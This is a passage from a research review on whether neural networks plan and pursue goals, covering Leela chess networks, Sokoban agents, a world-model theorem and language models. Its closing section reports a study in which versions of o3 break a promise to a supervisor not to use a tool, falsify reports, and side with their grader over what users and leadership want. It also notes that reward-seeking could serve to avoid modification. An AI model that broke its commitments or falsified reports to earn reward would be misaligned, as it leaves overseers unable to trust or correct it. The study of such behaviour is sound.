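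Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether Leela compares lines of play, using 609 puzzles in which it gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Interfering with the third move's destination in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. Cruz also found much weaker traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh. He concludes that Leela considers several lines, but he cannot say whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

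A newer Leela network seems to assess its candidate moves largely in parallel. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's activity into separate features and identified the 100 that most influenced each of its top two moves. The two sets shared an average of only 7 percent of their combined features, and less than 2 percent when the network strongly favored one move.

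The network evaluates at least two candidates and its output favors one of them, which is closer to search than following one line would be. But none of these experiments shows it using the result of one line to decide which line to examine next, as Leela's tree search does. Whether the network counts as an optimizer depends on how much of a search the definition requires.

### Solutions that disappear in the last layer

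A network that looks ahead may still not act on what it finds. Sandmann and colleagues passed the activity from each of Leela's layers directly to the policy head, to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. The moves get better with depth, and their rating rises from 351 before the first layer to 1670 after the second-to-last and 2268 at the end.

In many puzzles, however, an intermediate layer favored the correct move but the full network did not. Using Jenner and colleagues' criteria for difficult puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They kept a puzzle only if the full network gave more than 50 percent probability to each of the player's later moves after the earlier ones had been played, so Leela could finish the winning line if someone else started it. About 46 percent of the forgotten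 puzzles end in checkmate, and 87 percent involve a sacrifice. In 68 percent, Leela plays a quiet move instead. In 63 percent, the correct move remains the favorite until the final step of the last layer.

Look-ahead still works in these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments, the third move's destination again had an unusually large effect, and a probe identified it up to 79 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles. To test whether the network needs look-ahead to find these solutions, they examined 2,068 forgotten puzzles with signs of look-ahead, in which the second-to-last layer favored the correct move. Cutting the single connection in layer 12 made the second-to-last layer favor a different move in 29.9 percent of them, compared with 9.8 percent when the researchers cut all the head's other connections. At least some of the solutions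 therefore depend on look-ahead. In the other puzzles, the information may take another route, or a simpler pattern may be enough.

In 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after Leela's own choice. This doesn't establish that Leela prefers the move it doesn't play, because each rating takes a separate forward pass on a position the network doesn't receive when it chooses. In the puzzle position itself, the value head gives an average of 22 percent for a win, 42 percent for a draw and 36 percent for a loss. The chance of a win rises to 76 percent only after the correct move. In the forward pass that selects the move, the intermediate layers contain the solution, but the value head doesn't rate the position as winning.

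Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution. They used formulas from an old version of Stockfish to measure how each layer's favored moves affect factors such as king safety and threats. The late layers increasingly favor moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. They then calculated which change in the network's activity would make it give less weight to the opponent's threats, and applied it after the second-to-last layer. With this change, Leela solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles.

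In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129, which raised the success rate from 88.6 to 92.5 percent. Changes in random directions had much less effect. This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures, but the change does more than uncover solutions the network had already found, because the network also solved 34 percent of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Some of the improvement may come from more aggressive play, which suits puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices and checks. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their safety measures merely pick out such moves, and found that three of the four improved play by more than their association with these moves would predict.

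### The search that Leela learned from finds the move

The policy head learned to match a search, not to solve puzzles, so its failures on the forgotten puzzles could have come from the search. Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on those puzzles to see what the policy head should have produced. On average, 93.1 percent of the search's tries went to the correct move, which was the most-tried move in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. These positions probably never came up in training, but if they had, the loss would have pushed the policy head toward the correct move.

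The last layer makes the network's output worse in these puzzles but better elsewhere. The table shows the average training loss (lower is better) when the policy head takes its input from each of the last two layers.

| | Second-to-last layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles | 1.716 | 2.223 |
| Solved puzzles | 1.026 | 0.523 |

Across both sets, the last layer reduces the average loss from 1.21 to 0.98. Training lowers the average loss using the same weights for every position, so it can keep an adjustment that usually helps even if it makes a minority of good answers worse.

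A direct optimizer can correct such an answer by doing more computation on the position. With the search switched back on and limited to evaluating 8 positions, Leela plays the correct first move in 54 percent of the forgotten puzzles. This rises to 92 percent with a limit of 128 and 99 percent with a limit of 2,048.

### Trying to win, to imitate, or neither

The network can naturally be described as trying to win and sometimes making mistakes. This description predicts much of its play in new positions, and intent alignment allows for mistakes. But people usually explain mistakes by a lack of skill or a false belief, and neither fits the forgotten puzzles well. The intermediate layers can find the correct move. The value head's low estimate looks like a false belief that the position isn't winning, but it has a different explanation.

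Sandmann and colleagues compared this estimate with an average of the value head's ratings of the positions after each legal move, weighted by how likely the policy head is to choose that move. In forgotten puzzles, the average is a 23.0 percent chance of winning, close to the direct estimate of 21.6 percent. The value head may therefore give a low chance of winning because the policy head is unlikely to choose the winning move. If so, the low estimate can't also be the reason the policy head is unlikely to choose it.

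One could instead describe the network as trying to imitate a search. This fits its training better, but a perfect imitator would also play the solution in nearly all the forgotten puzzles, so the same moves count as mistakes under either description. The two descriptions lead to different predictions only where the search misses the win, which happened in 49 of the 8,648 puzzles.

Ruoss and colleagues' network gives a clearer contrast between imitating a teacher and trying to win. Its teacher's scores are the same for every forced mate, so a faithful imitator would dither between them. A player trying to win would dither only if it wrongly thought these moves were all equally sure to win. But the network was trained to match the teacher's scores, so Christiano's warning against inferring a system's motives from its training objective still applies. None of the experiments on Leela found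 anything inside its network that represents the search's output as a target to match.

The network may also have no single aim. Look-ahead favors the sacrifice, learned caution favors the quiet move, and the position determines which prevails. Turner thinks the maze mouse's impulses toward the cheese and the corner compete in a similar way. This account best explains why weakening the caution often brings the sacrifice back. It also fits a position analyzed by Lin and colleagues, in which White can checkmate immediately by moving the queen to h7. The newer Leela network gave this move a probability of 28.8 percent and gave a pawn capture 35.8 percent. When the researchers removed White's pawn on g2, which seems irrelevant to the checkmate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7 percent. They traced the difference to features related to defense. A player who had found the mate and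 wanted only to win would play it with or without the pawn.

However, Leela's caution needn't be a separate aim. Safe moves usually help to win, which is presumably why training favored them, and a person who dislikes sacrifices can still be trying to win. But someone who had worked out a forced mate would normally stop being cautious and play it. Leela often stays cautious in such positions, so its caution there is more like the overtrained rat's lever pressing.

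Finding look-ahead inside a network therefore doesn't establish what the network is trying to do. The assumption that Leela is trying to win is a good guide to most of its moves, but in the forgotten puzzles, the part of the network that most resembles planning doesn't determine the move. The complete engine can more plausibly be said to be trying to win. It contains the same cautious network, but it also compares lines, scores checkmates by the rules of the game, and recovers almost all the forgotten solutions given enough time.

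## A Sokoban network that learned to plan

A policy might predict where its actions lead without running anything like a chess engine's search. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, give a definition of planning that allows for this. They define a policy as planning toward internally represented goals if it regularly chooses actions by predicting which ones will bring about certain outcomes it favors, and they call those outcomes its goals.

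Their clearest example is PlaNet, a model-based agent with three learned parts. One estimates the current state of the world, another predicts how an action will change it, and a third predicts the reward. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each leads, adds up the predicted rewards and uses the totals to refine its plan. Better predictions of what actions do will make PlaNet more competent, but if its reward model is wrong, they will also make it more effective at pursuing the wrong thing.

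Ngo and colleagues conjecture that a single model-free network could do the same without separate parts. It would have to learn to represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly in its weights and activity. They say the extent to which existing networks do this is an open question, but they cite some evidence of it, including a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Other researchers have since examined networks of this design in unusual detail.

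### A puzzle with irreversible moves

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push a box by walking into it but can't pull it, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares.

The scoring can also reward short-sighted moves. Each box pushed onto a target earns 1 point, pushing it off again loses 1, finishing the level earns 10, and every step subtracts a small amount. A player who pushes the first box onto the nearest target gains a point immediately but may block the only way to another target and miss the 10 points for finishing, so it helps to work out the later pushes before making the first.

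In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on such levels with model-free reinforcement learning. Their best version runs three layers three times before each move, so information passes through nine layers. Because the network is recurrent, it can also keep working on a puzzle from one move to the next. Its design includes no model of how moves change the board and no procedure for comparing plans.

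Many definitions of planning require explicit look-ahead with a model. Guez and colleagues ask how to classify a network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly, and they measure planning by its effects. They expect a planner to cope with new situations, learn from little data and do better when it has more time.

After a billion training steps, the network solved 99 percent of test levels. A large feedforward network solved 96 percent, and a network built to simulate future moves solved 84 percent. When Guez and colleagues used only 10,000 levels for training, the network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training ones. For a smaller version, with one layer that runs once per move, the gap was 33.5 points. On levels with seven boxes, instead of the four used in training, performance dropped by 3.5 percent for the full network and 18.5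 percent for the smaller one.

To test the effect of extra time, the researchers held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running. The network then solved about 5 percent more of the medium-difficulty levels, whereas a lookup table would not improve with extra time.

The network sometimes takes extra time without anyone forcing it to. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained another network of this design and noticed that the player often walks in a circle early in a level. This loses 0.1 points per step and leaves the board unchanged. But the plan inside the network, which they had found a way to read, changed 60 percent faster during these circles than at other times. They also tried training with an option to stand still, which carried a slightly smaller penalty than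 walking. The network then spent just as many steps on its detours but stood still for more of them, as one would expect if the benefit came from the time and not the walking. Someone who saw only the network's moves would probably mistake these detours for aimless behavior.

### Reading the plan from the network

Extra time could also help a network that relies on complicated rules of thumb. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for planning inside a network of the same design. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions.

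At each layer, this network has 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained a probe to predict from one square's numbers which way the agent will next push a box off that square, if it ever does. A similar probe predicted the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if at all. Each probe has five possible answers and only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to work out the answer itself. Both did far better than probes trained on the board itself. Adding the numbers for neighboring squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store each part of its plan at the square where that part will happen.

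The predicted pushes, drawn as arrows on the board, form routes from boxes to targets. These routes grow while the network runs. Some parts extend forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several grow at once, much as in a parallel bidirectional search. In one level, a longer route replaces an obvious one that doesn't work. In another, a box's route switches to a different target. While the player had to wait five steps before moving, the arrows matched its later moves more and more closely.

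Bush and colleagues rely mostly on examples like these to show that the network evaluates plans, so their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that it forms plans. Their evidence that plans influence behavior comes from experiments on levels they built, 200 in which the agent can walk a short or a long way to the boxes and 200 in which it can push one box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the network takes the short route. The researchers then added to its activity the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random patterns.

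| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | With random patterns | Box goes the long way | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effects of random patterns varied widely, but the probes' patterns clearly had a larger effect. Plans and the benefit of extra time also appeared together in training. Among versions of the network saved during the first 50 million steps, those with more readable plans gained more from five steps of waiting.

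In the cheese maze, editing the mouse's network could send the mouse to a different place. Bush and colleagues' edits to the Sokoban network changed the route, but the boxes still ended up on targets, as one would expect if the edited activity represents a means and something else in the network represents the end.

Taufeeque and colleagues saw a stronger sign of this when they edited single pushes in difficult levels. The agent followed the edit only 49.3 percent of the time, and the edits seemed to fail when the new push would have left a box stuck. The figure was 82.5 percent if they counted a success whenever the agent could be redirected in at least one way that didn't obviously trap a box. Once they stopped editing, the network usually found a better plan and followed it. These results don't show that the network was protecting its goal, because the researchers edited only one square,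 and the edits may have failed simply because the rest of the network still contained the old plan.

### How a route grows

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used the weights of the network that paces to work out much of its planning procedure. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers covering the board, and 59 of them represent the plan. One channel, for example, is active on squares from which a box will later move down. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others reach about 50 moves ahead, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions.

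To check these labels, the researchers erased what the 59 plan channels had retained from earlier steps, and the network's success rate fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, compared with 41.3 percent for 37 randomly chosen plan channels.

Suppose a box stands on square 2 of a straight corridor and the target is on square 6. When the board appears, "push right" activity starts at the box and at square 5, one push from the target. One set of weights copies this activity forward to the next square, and another copies it backward, so it spreads from 2 to 3 and from 5 to 4, completing the route. Other weights let routes turn corners. Taufeeque and colleagues regard these weights as part of a transition model, because they mark the square a box would reach after a push.

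Routes that run into a wall have to be removed. Walls produce negative activity, and the same weights carry it back along the route until the route fades. In one large level, a route growing from the target hit a wall and faded back to the last fork, and the other branch replaced it. When the researchers forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the network planned to push the box through the wall. They repeated this edit in many other places where a route was about to fade. The route survived 85.1 percent of the time in the long-range channels and 48.9 percent in the short-range ones, where negative activity also has other uses.

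The network also has to choose between routes that both work. On each square, activity for each direction suppresses activity for the others, until only the strongest remains. In a level where a box could go down and then right, or right and then down, both routes appeared at first and one soon vanished. Both routes stayed when the connections between the two directions were cut. The network breaks such ties in favor of "down" only because its weights strengthen that direction slightly more.

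Four networks trained from other random starting points developed similar channels and spreading weights, and most showed the same competition between directions. The explanation is incomplete because Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the channels or explain why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan.

### Whether the network compares plans by their value

A mesa-optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, searches for outputs that score high on an objective represented inside it. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the Sokoban network doesn't do this. They had found a plan inside the network, but no values assigned to competing plans. Extra time also didn't help the network more on levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine more positions.

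In the 2026 revision of their later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion and present the network as proof that agents of this kind exist. They now think that activity in the plan channels marks a route, and that the strength of this activity determines whether the route survives. Targets strengthen the activity and walls weaken it, so in some ways it resembles $Q(s,a)$, the estimated value of taking an action in a given situation.

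This activity doesn't take the length of a route into account, as a proper estimate of reward would, even though every step reduces the reward by 0.1 points. The network usually chooses shorter routes because their two ends meet sooner. The researchers demonstrated this by inserting two unfinished routes for the same box into the network's memory. One was 13 squares long and the other 7, and each lacked only its last two squares. The network completed both and chose the longer one, whose activity happened to be stronger. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one still lacked two, the network chose the shorter one.

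The long route needed six more pushes, which lowered the score by 0.6 points. A network that compared the two plans by expected reward would have chosen the short one both times. This network compares the strength of activity on individual squares rather than a represented value for each whole plan. That strength depends partly on which route arrives first and partly on accidents such as the preference for "down". The network also plans for each box separately, and nobody has explained what determines when it switches from one box to another.

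Taufeeque and colleagues can reply that a mesa-optimizer's objective needn't match the reward it was trained on. Perhaps this network's objective is just to connect each box to a target by an open route. The network generates alternatives, discards those that fail and settles on one, so there is a reasonable case for calling the process a search. The case for an explicit objective is weaker because, although the network represents the targets, the preference for reaching them is spread through the same weights that build the routes, and no separate part scores a finished plan.

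Ngo and colleagues' definition fits better because it doesn't require such a score. An open route from a box to a target amounts to a prediction that certain pushes will move the box there, and the network acts on that prediction. By this definition, the network plans toward the goal of getting boxes onto targets.

Knowing the mechanism also helps to distinguish what the network aims at from what it can do. The network trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls. It can solve one particular level enlarged to 20 by 20 but not the same level at 40 by 40. On the larger board, the routes inside the network start growing as usual but fade before they connect. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that sustain this activity by 1.2, the network solved the 40 by 40 level. Its earlier failure, which from outside could look like losing track of the goal, was due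 to the limited range of its planning.

The Sokoban network can plan, but like AlphaZero's network, it receives no information about the scoring rule. It would presumably keep pushing boxes onto targets even if doing so started to lower its score.

### Extracting a world model from behavior

The Sokoban network learned part of a world model even though it was never trained to predict the next state of the board. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned something similar.

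Their theorem assumes a world with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the rules stay the same, the agent can fully observe the current state, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent receives a goal as part of its input and always takes the same action when given the same history and goal. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a place and then doing something there, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to some depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, so $\delta=0.1$ means that it is at least 90 percent as likely to succeed as an ideal agent.

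In the proof, an investigator extracts the model by offering the agent bets. Suppose the corridor robot's wheels sometimes slip, so that a step right from square 3 reaches square 4 only 70 percent of the time. The investigator, who doesn't know this figure, asks the robot to attempt that step ten times and gives it a goal it can meet in either of two ways. If the robot begins by moving left, it must reach square 4 in at most $r$ of the ten attempts, and if it begins by moving right, it must reach square 4 in more than $r$.

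With $r=6$, "at most 6" succeeds 35 percent of the time and "more than 6" succeeds 65 percent, so an ideal robot begins by moving right. With $r=7$, "at most 7" succeeds 62 percent of the time and "more than 7" succeeds 38 percent, so it begins by moving left. The investigator only has to find the value of $r$ at which the first move switches. A switch between 6 and 7 means the probability of reaching square 4 is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts narrow the range, and the same procedure works for every other state and action.

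For an imperfect agent, the switch may come slightly too early or too late. If $P$ is the true probability of some transition and $\hat P$ is the extracted estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P=0.7$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001. An agent with only a tenth of the ideal chance of success needs a depth of 901 to guarantee an error of at most 0.07. So even an agent that fails often must contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences. But the model needn't be informative about rare events. For an event that happens once in a thousand tries, the bound at depth 101 with $\delta=0.1$ is nearly 0.005, about five times the true probability.

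Agents that only have to get the next step right are an exception. A robot with the goal of being on square 4 after its next move should step right from square 3 whether this works 70 percent or 99 percent of the time. It needs to know which action is best but not how well the action works. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal agent of this kind reveals nothing about the transition probabilities, so it doesn't need a world model.

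Another test of the extraction used agents trained in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The extracted models were still fairly accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything and agents that choose at random. For random choices, $\delta$ must be less than one half. In the betting example, for instance, an agent that flips a coin between the two options always succeeds half the time, so it would meet a requirement of 50 percent without revealing anything about the wheels.

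### Containing a model without searching

Richens and colleagues say they have proved that a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their procedure tests only what the agent would do, so it can't distinguish between ways of producing the same answers. Suppose someone asks an ideal planner every possible question and records the answers in a table. The table's answers switch between 6 and 7 just as the planner's do, so the investigator extracts the same 70 percent. But the investigator has to reconstruct the prediction of what a step right will do by comparing many entries, because no part of the table contains it.

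A real network is far too small to store such a table, so a general agent probably represents how its world works more compactly. Even then, it might use this knowledge only to recognize which action suits a situation, without generating and comparing plans. Search requires some way to predict the consequences of actions, but an agent can have the information for such predictions without searching.

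The theorem also requires a known goal. Richens and colleagues point out that planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, while inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their method derives a world model from a policy and its goals. Someone who wants to find out what an unfamiliar network is trying to do can't start by assuming the answer. If they assume the wrong goal, the extracted world model may be wrong too.

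The theorem does not apply to the Sokoban network, because nobody gives the network different goals and some states of the game cannot be reached from others. A box in a corner, for example, can never return to the middle of the board. The evidence that the network has a world model comes from its weights. The model is only partial, but the weights that mark where a push would take a box also build the network's plans, and reversing the activity at a wall can make it plan a route through the wall. An agent could satisfy every condition of the theorem without using its model in this way.

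## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. In a single forward pass, the network reads all the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token. A simple program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers first train the network to predict existing text. For models that reason in writing, they then add reinforcement learning. The model attempts programming problems, for example, and training strengthens whatever led to code that passed the tests. The model learns to reason at length in writing before it answers.

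These models are a mixed case. Each token is as amortized as a move by Leela's policy head. But in its reasoning, a model may list several ways to fix a bug, work out what each would break and choose one, which is explicit search by any ordinary standard. Leela's search was a separate program that people wrote, whereas in a language model the same network generates the options, evaluates them and takes that evaluation as input.

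Whether a language model searches depends on whether "the model" means the network or the network together with its text. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls planning implicit if the plan is in the network's activity and explicit if it is in the output. It quotes an argument by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and others that a system which takes constant time per token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Even if this is right, it applies only to the network by itself. A model that needs its text to reason can still be the one reasoning, just as a person who needs pencil and paper to multiply two six-digit numbers is still the one multiplying.

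Where an aim is stored matters to whether a model can be said to be trying to achieve it. An aim in the weights is present in every conversation, possibly without ever appearing in the text, whereas a plan that exists only in the text can be read by anyone and disappears when the conversation ends.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a small example of implicit planning in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could have improvised until the end of the line and only then looked for a word that rhymed and made sense, which is what the researchers had expected to find.

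To check, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute network that approximates Haiku's computation using 30 million features, many of which stand for a recognizable concept. At the line break, before Haiku had written the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made "habit" the likely ending and changed the words leading up to it. In the version that Maar and colleagues reproduce, the man's hunger "was a powerful habit", without the comparison that had led up to "rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time.

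"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports planned words in only about half of the poems examined. Claude 3.5 Haiku may not always plan, or the features the method identifies may miss some of its plans. The paper also reports that the method gives satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the examples it presents are the successes.

Maar and colleagues got similar results with a simpler method on 23 open-weight models. They recorded a model's activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted its activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "sick", and added a multiple of the difference at a single token. This usually changed the rhyme of the next line. To test whether the model had chosen the middle of that line to prepare for the rhyme, they deleted the first line and the final word and had the model finish the second line again. Every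 model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. Steering also worked on answers to questions. Steering a model from "eye" toward "heart" made it write "a" more often and "an" less often, although the article comes before the noun.

The planned word works much like a goal representation that steers action. Editing it changes the word the line ends on, and the model finds new words to lead up to it. With the maze mouse, one could say the edit misinformed the network about where the cheese was, but that explanation is harder to apply here. The language model learned to predict text, though, so its "rabbit" features could be a forecast of how the line will end rather than an aim. The two are hard to separate because the same network predicts the line and writes it. Models trained only to predict text showed the effect too, though usually more weakly than versions tuned to follow instructions,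 so this kind of planning doesn't require reinforcement learning.

### Finding the way across a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave a longer task to GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing. The model received a text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square, choosing one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

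The researchers compared the model's moves with those of an optimal policy. The model moved optimally 97.3 percent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 percent on the largest. They then mirrored the grids, rotated them by a quarter turn, flipped them along a diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. An agent that habitually headed right, like the one in CoinRun, would have done much worse on some of the altered grids. Assuming that the model is trying to reach the goal square therefore predicts its behavior quite well.

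The assumption that the model is trying to reach the goal predicts its behavior less well when there is a key on the floor. When the model needed the key to open a door on the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves went toward the key. In another layout, with two equally short routes, it took the key in 67.3 percent of runs. An agent indifferent to the key would presumably take it about half the time.

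Like GPT-OSS-20B, Langosco and colleagues' maze agent collected keys it couldn't use, but its training had rewarded it for opening chests with keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-20B instead learned a general association between keys and progress in games. If so, the model gets one target from the text and another from its weights, and its written reasoning doesn't always suppress the one from its weights.

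A bad move can also come from lack of ability. *Evaluating the goal-directedness of large language models* (Everitt et al., 2025), cited by Arghal and colleagues, measures goal-directedness relative to what a model is capable of. It found that goal-directedness differs from performance and carries over between tasks. Suppose a job has three independent parts, and a model manages each part 90 percent of the time when tested on it alone. If the model fully used these abilities, it would finish the whole job about 73 percent of the time. If it finishes only 40 percent of the time, lack of ability at the separate parts doesn't explain the shortfall.

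Arghal and colleagues instead tried to measure the model's beliefs by training a probe to decode the contents of each square from the network's activity just before the reasoning began. The decoded maps were imprecise about walls, but on average they placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, even on the largest grids. The researchers then worked out which moves would have been optimal if the decoded map had been correct.

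| Grids | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Share of bad moves that are optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Few walls | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Mazes | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

The last column suggests that many of the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal. Intent alignment requires separating aims from beliefs in this way, which scores based only on behavior can't do. But the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. In open areas, two of the four directions often lead toward a given square, so a bad move has a fair chance of looking good on an inaccurate map. The moves also usually fit the real grid better than the decoded one, which means the model had information that the probe missed.

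The decoded maps were 75 percent accurate before the network reasoned and 60 percent accurate afterwards. Another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 percent, but it predicted the next five moves better from the activity before reasoning (7.3 percent, against 0.1 percent for guessing). Arghal and colleagues think that during reasoning the network's activity shifts from representing the surroundings to representing the immediate step. Perhaps its activity also no longer has to encode the route, because the network has written the route down.

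By the end of its reasoning, the model gives its chosen move a probability close to 1, so the researchers had to run it repeatedly to measure its uncertainty. The final forward pass mostly reads out a decision already reached in the text. So in this task, the system that chooses the route is the network together with its text.

None of this shows that the network uses the information the probes decode. The model's moves didn't change when Arghal and colleagues replaced activity in a single layer at the kind of token where their probes worked. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in all layers at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or just before the move. The Sokoban experiments gave much better evidence that a decoded plan guides behavior.

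### Teaching o3 what its grader rewards

Unlike the maze mouse, a language model has read a great deal about how models like it are trained, so it could learn to aim at the reward process itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior.

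As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and an intent-aligned one behave identically. Højmark and colleagues therefore taught the model that the two had come apart. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and transcripts that described, for example, a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they had both copies write code. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines the result as

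$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

Here $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the code has feature $f$, such as list comprehensions. In the first term, the grader $G$ wants $f$ and the other party $D$ wants the opposite. In the second term, their preferences are swapped. A model that ignores both parties scores 0, and one that always obeys the grader scores 1.

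The two parties' preferences must conflict because a model may otherwise infer that one party wants what the other wants. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues taught a model only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, and used them. Similarly, a model that writes what the grader likes might have inferred that users like it too.

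The researchers applied the method to four versions of o3, saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short Python problems but uncertain on some other tests.

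They also tested behavior more serious than coding style. In one case, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
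| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version already broke the promise close to 87 percent of the time before it read any documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed a similar pattern.

### Why a changed belief is good evidence

If the late version had broken promises out of habit, new information about the grader should have made little difference. The documents described what each party preferred but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model had no example to copy, and no one had rewarded it for keeping promises. It had to combine what it learned from the documents with what it knew about its task, much as Adams and Dickinson's rats combined their new dislike of a food with their knowledge of the lever. The description that the model does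 what it believes the grader rewards also covers its behavior on quotation marks, loops and promises, whereas a list of stored responses would need a separate entry for each.

Several other explanations remain. The documents about the grader may have been more convincing than the others, though this can't explain why the gap grew, since every version read the same documents. Later versions might absorb documents better or remember them more often because they reason for longer. Højmark and colleagues checked for this and found it didn't account for the results. Training on the documents may also have changed the model in unintended ways.

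A rival explanation that is harder to rule out is that the model has learned a general rule of the form "if something earns a high score, produce it". Reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks with different tests would be a good way to teach such a rule. The model would then resemble the network with two levers, which responded to changes in the value of food because its training had included such changes. But a model that can apply the rule to any grader, using information from training documents or a stray line in a prompt, is already close to doing what most people mean by trying to please. Whether this counts as trying depends on whether one thinks trying requires more than a flexible connection between belief and action.

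The method also doesn't reveal why a model wants to please the grader. It may value approval for its own sake or as a way to avoid modification and pursue something else later. The evidence for a rise comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks.

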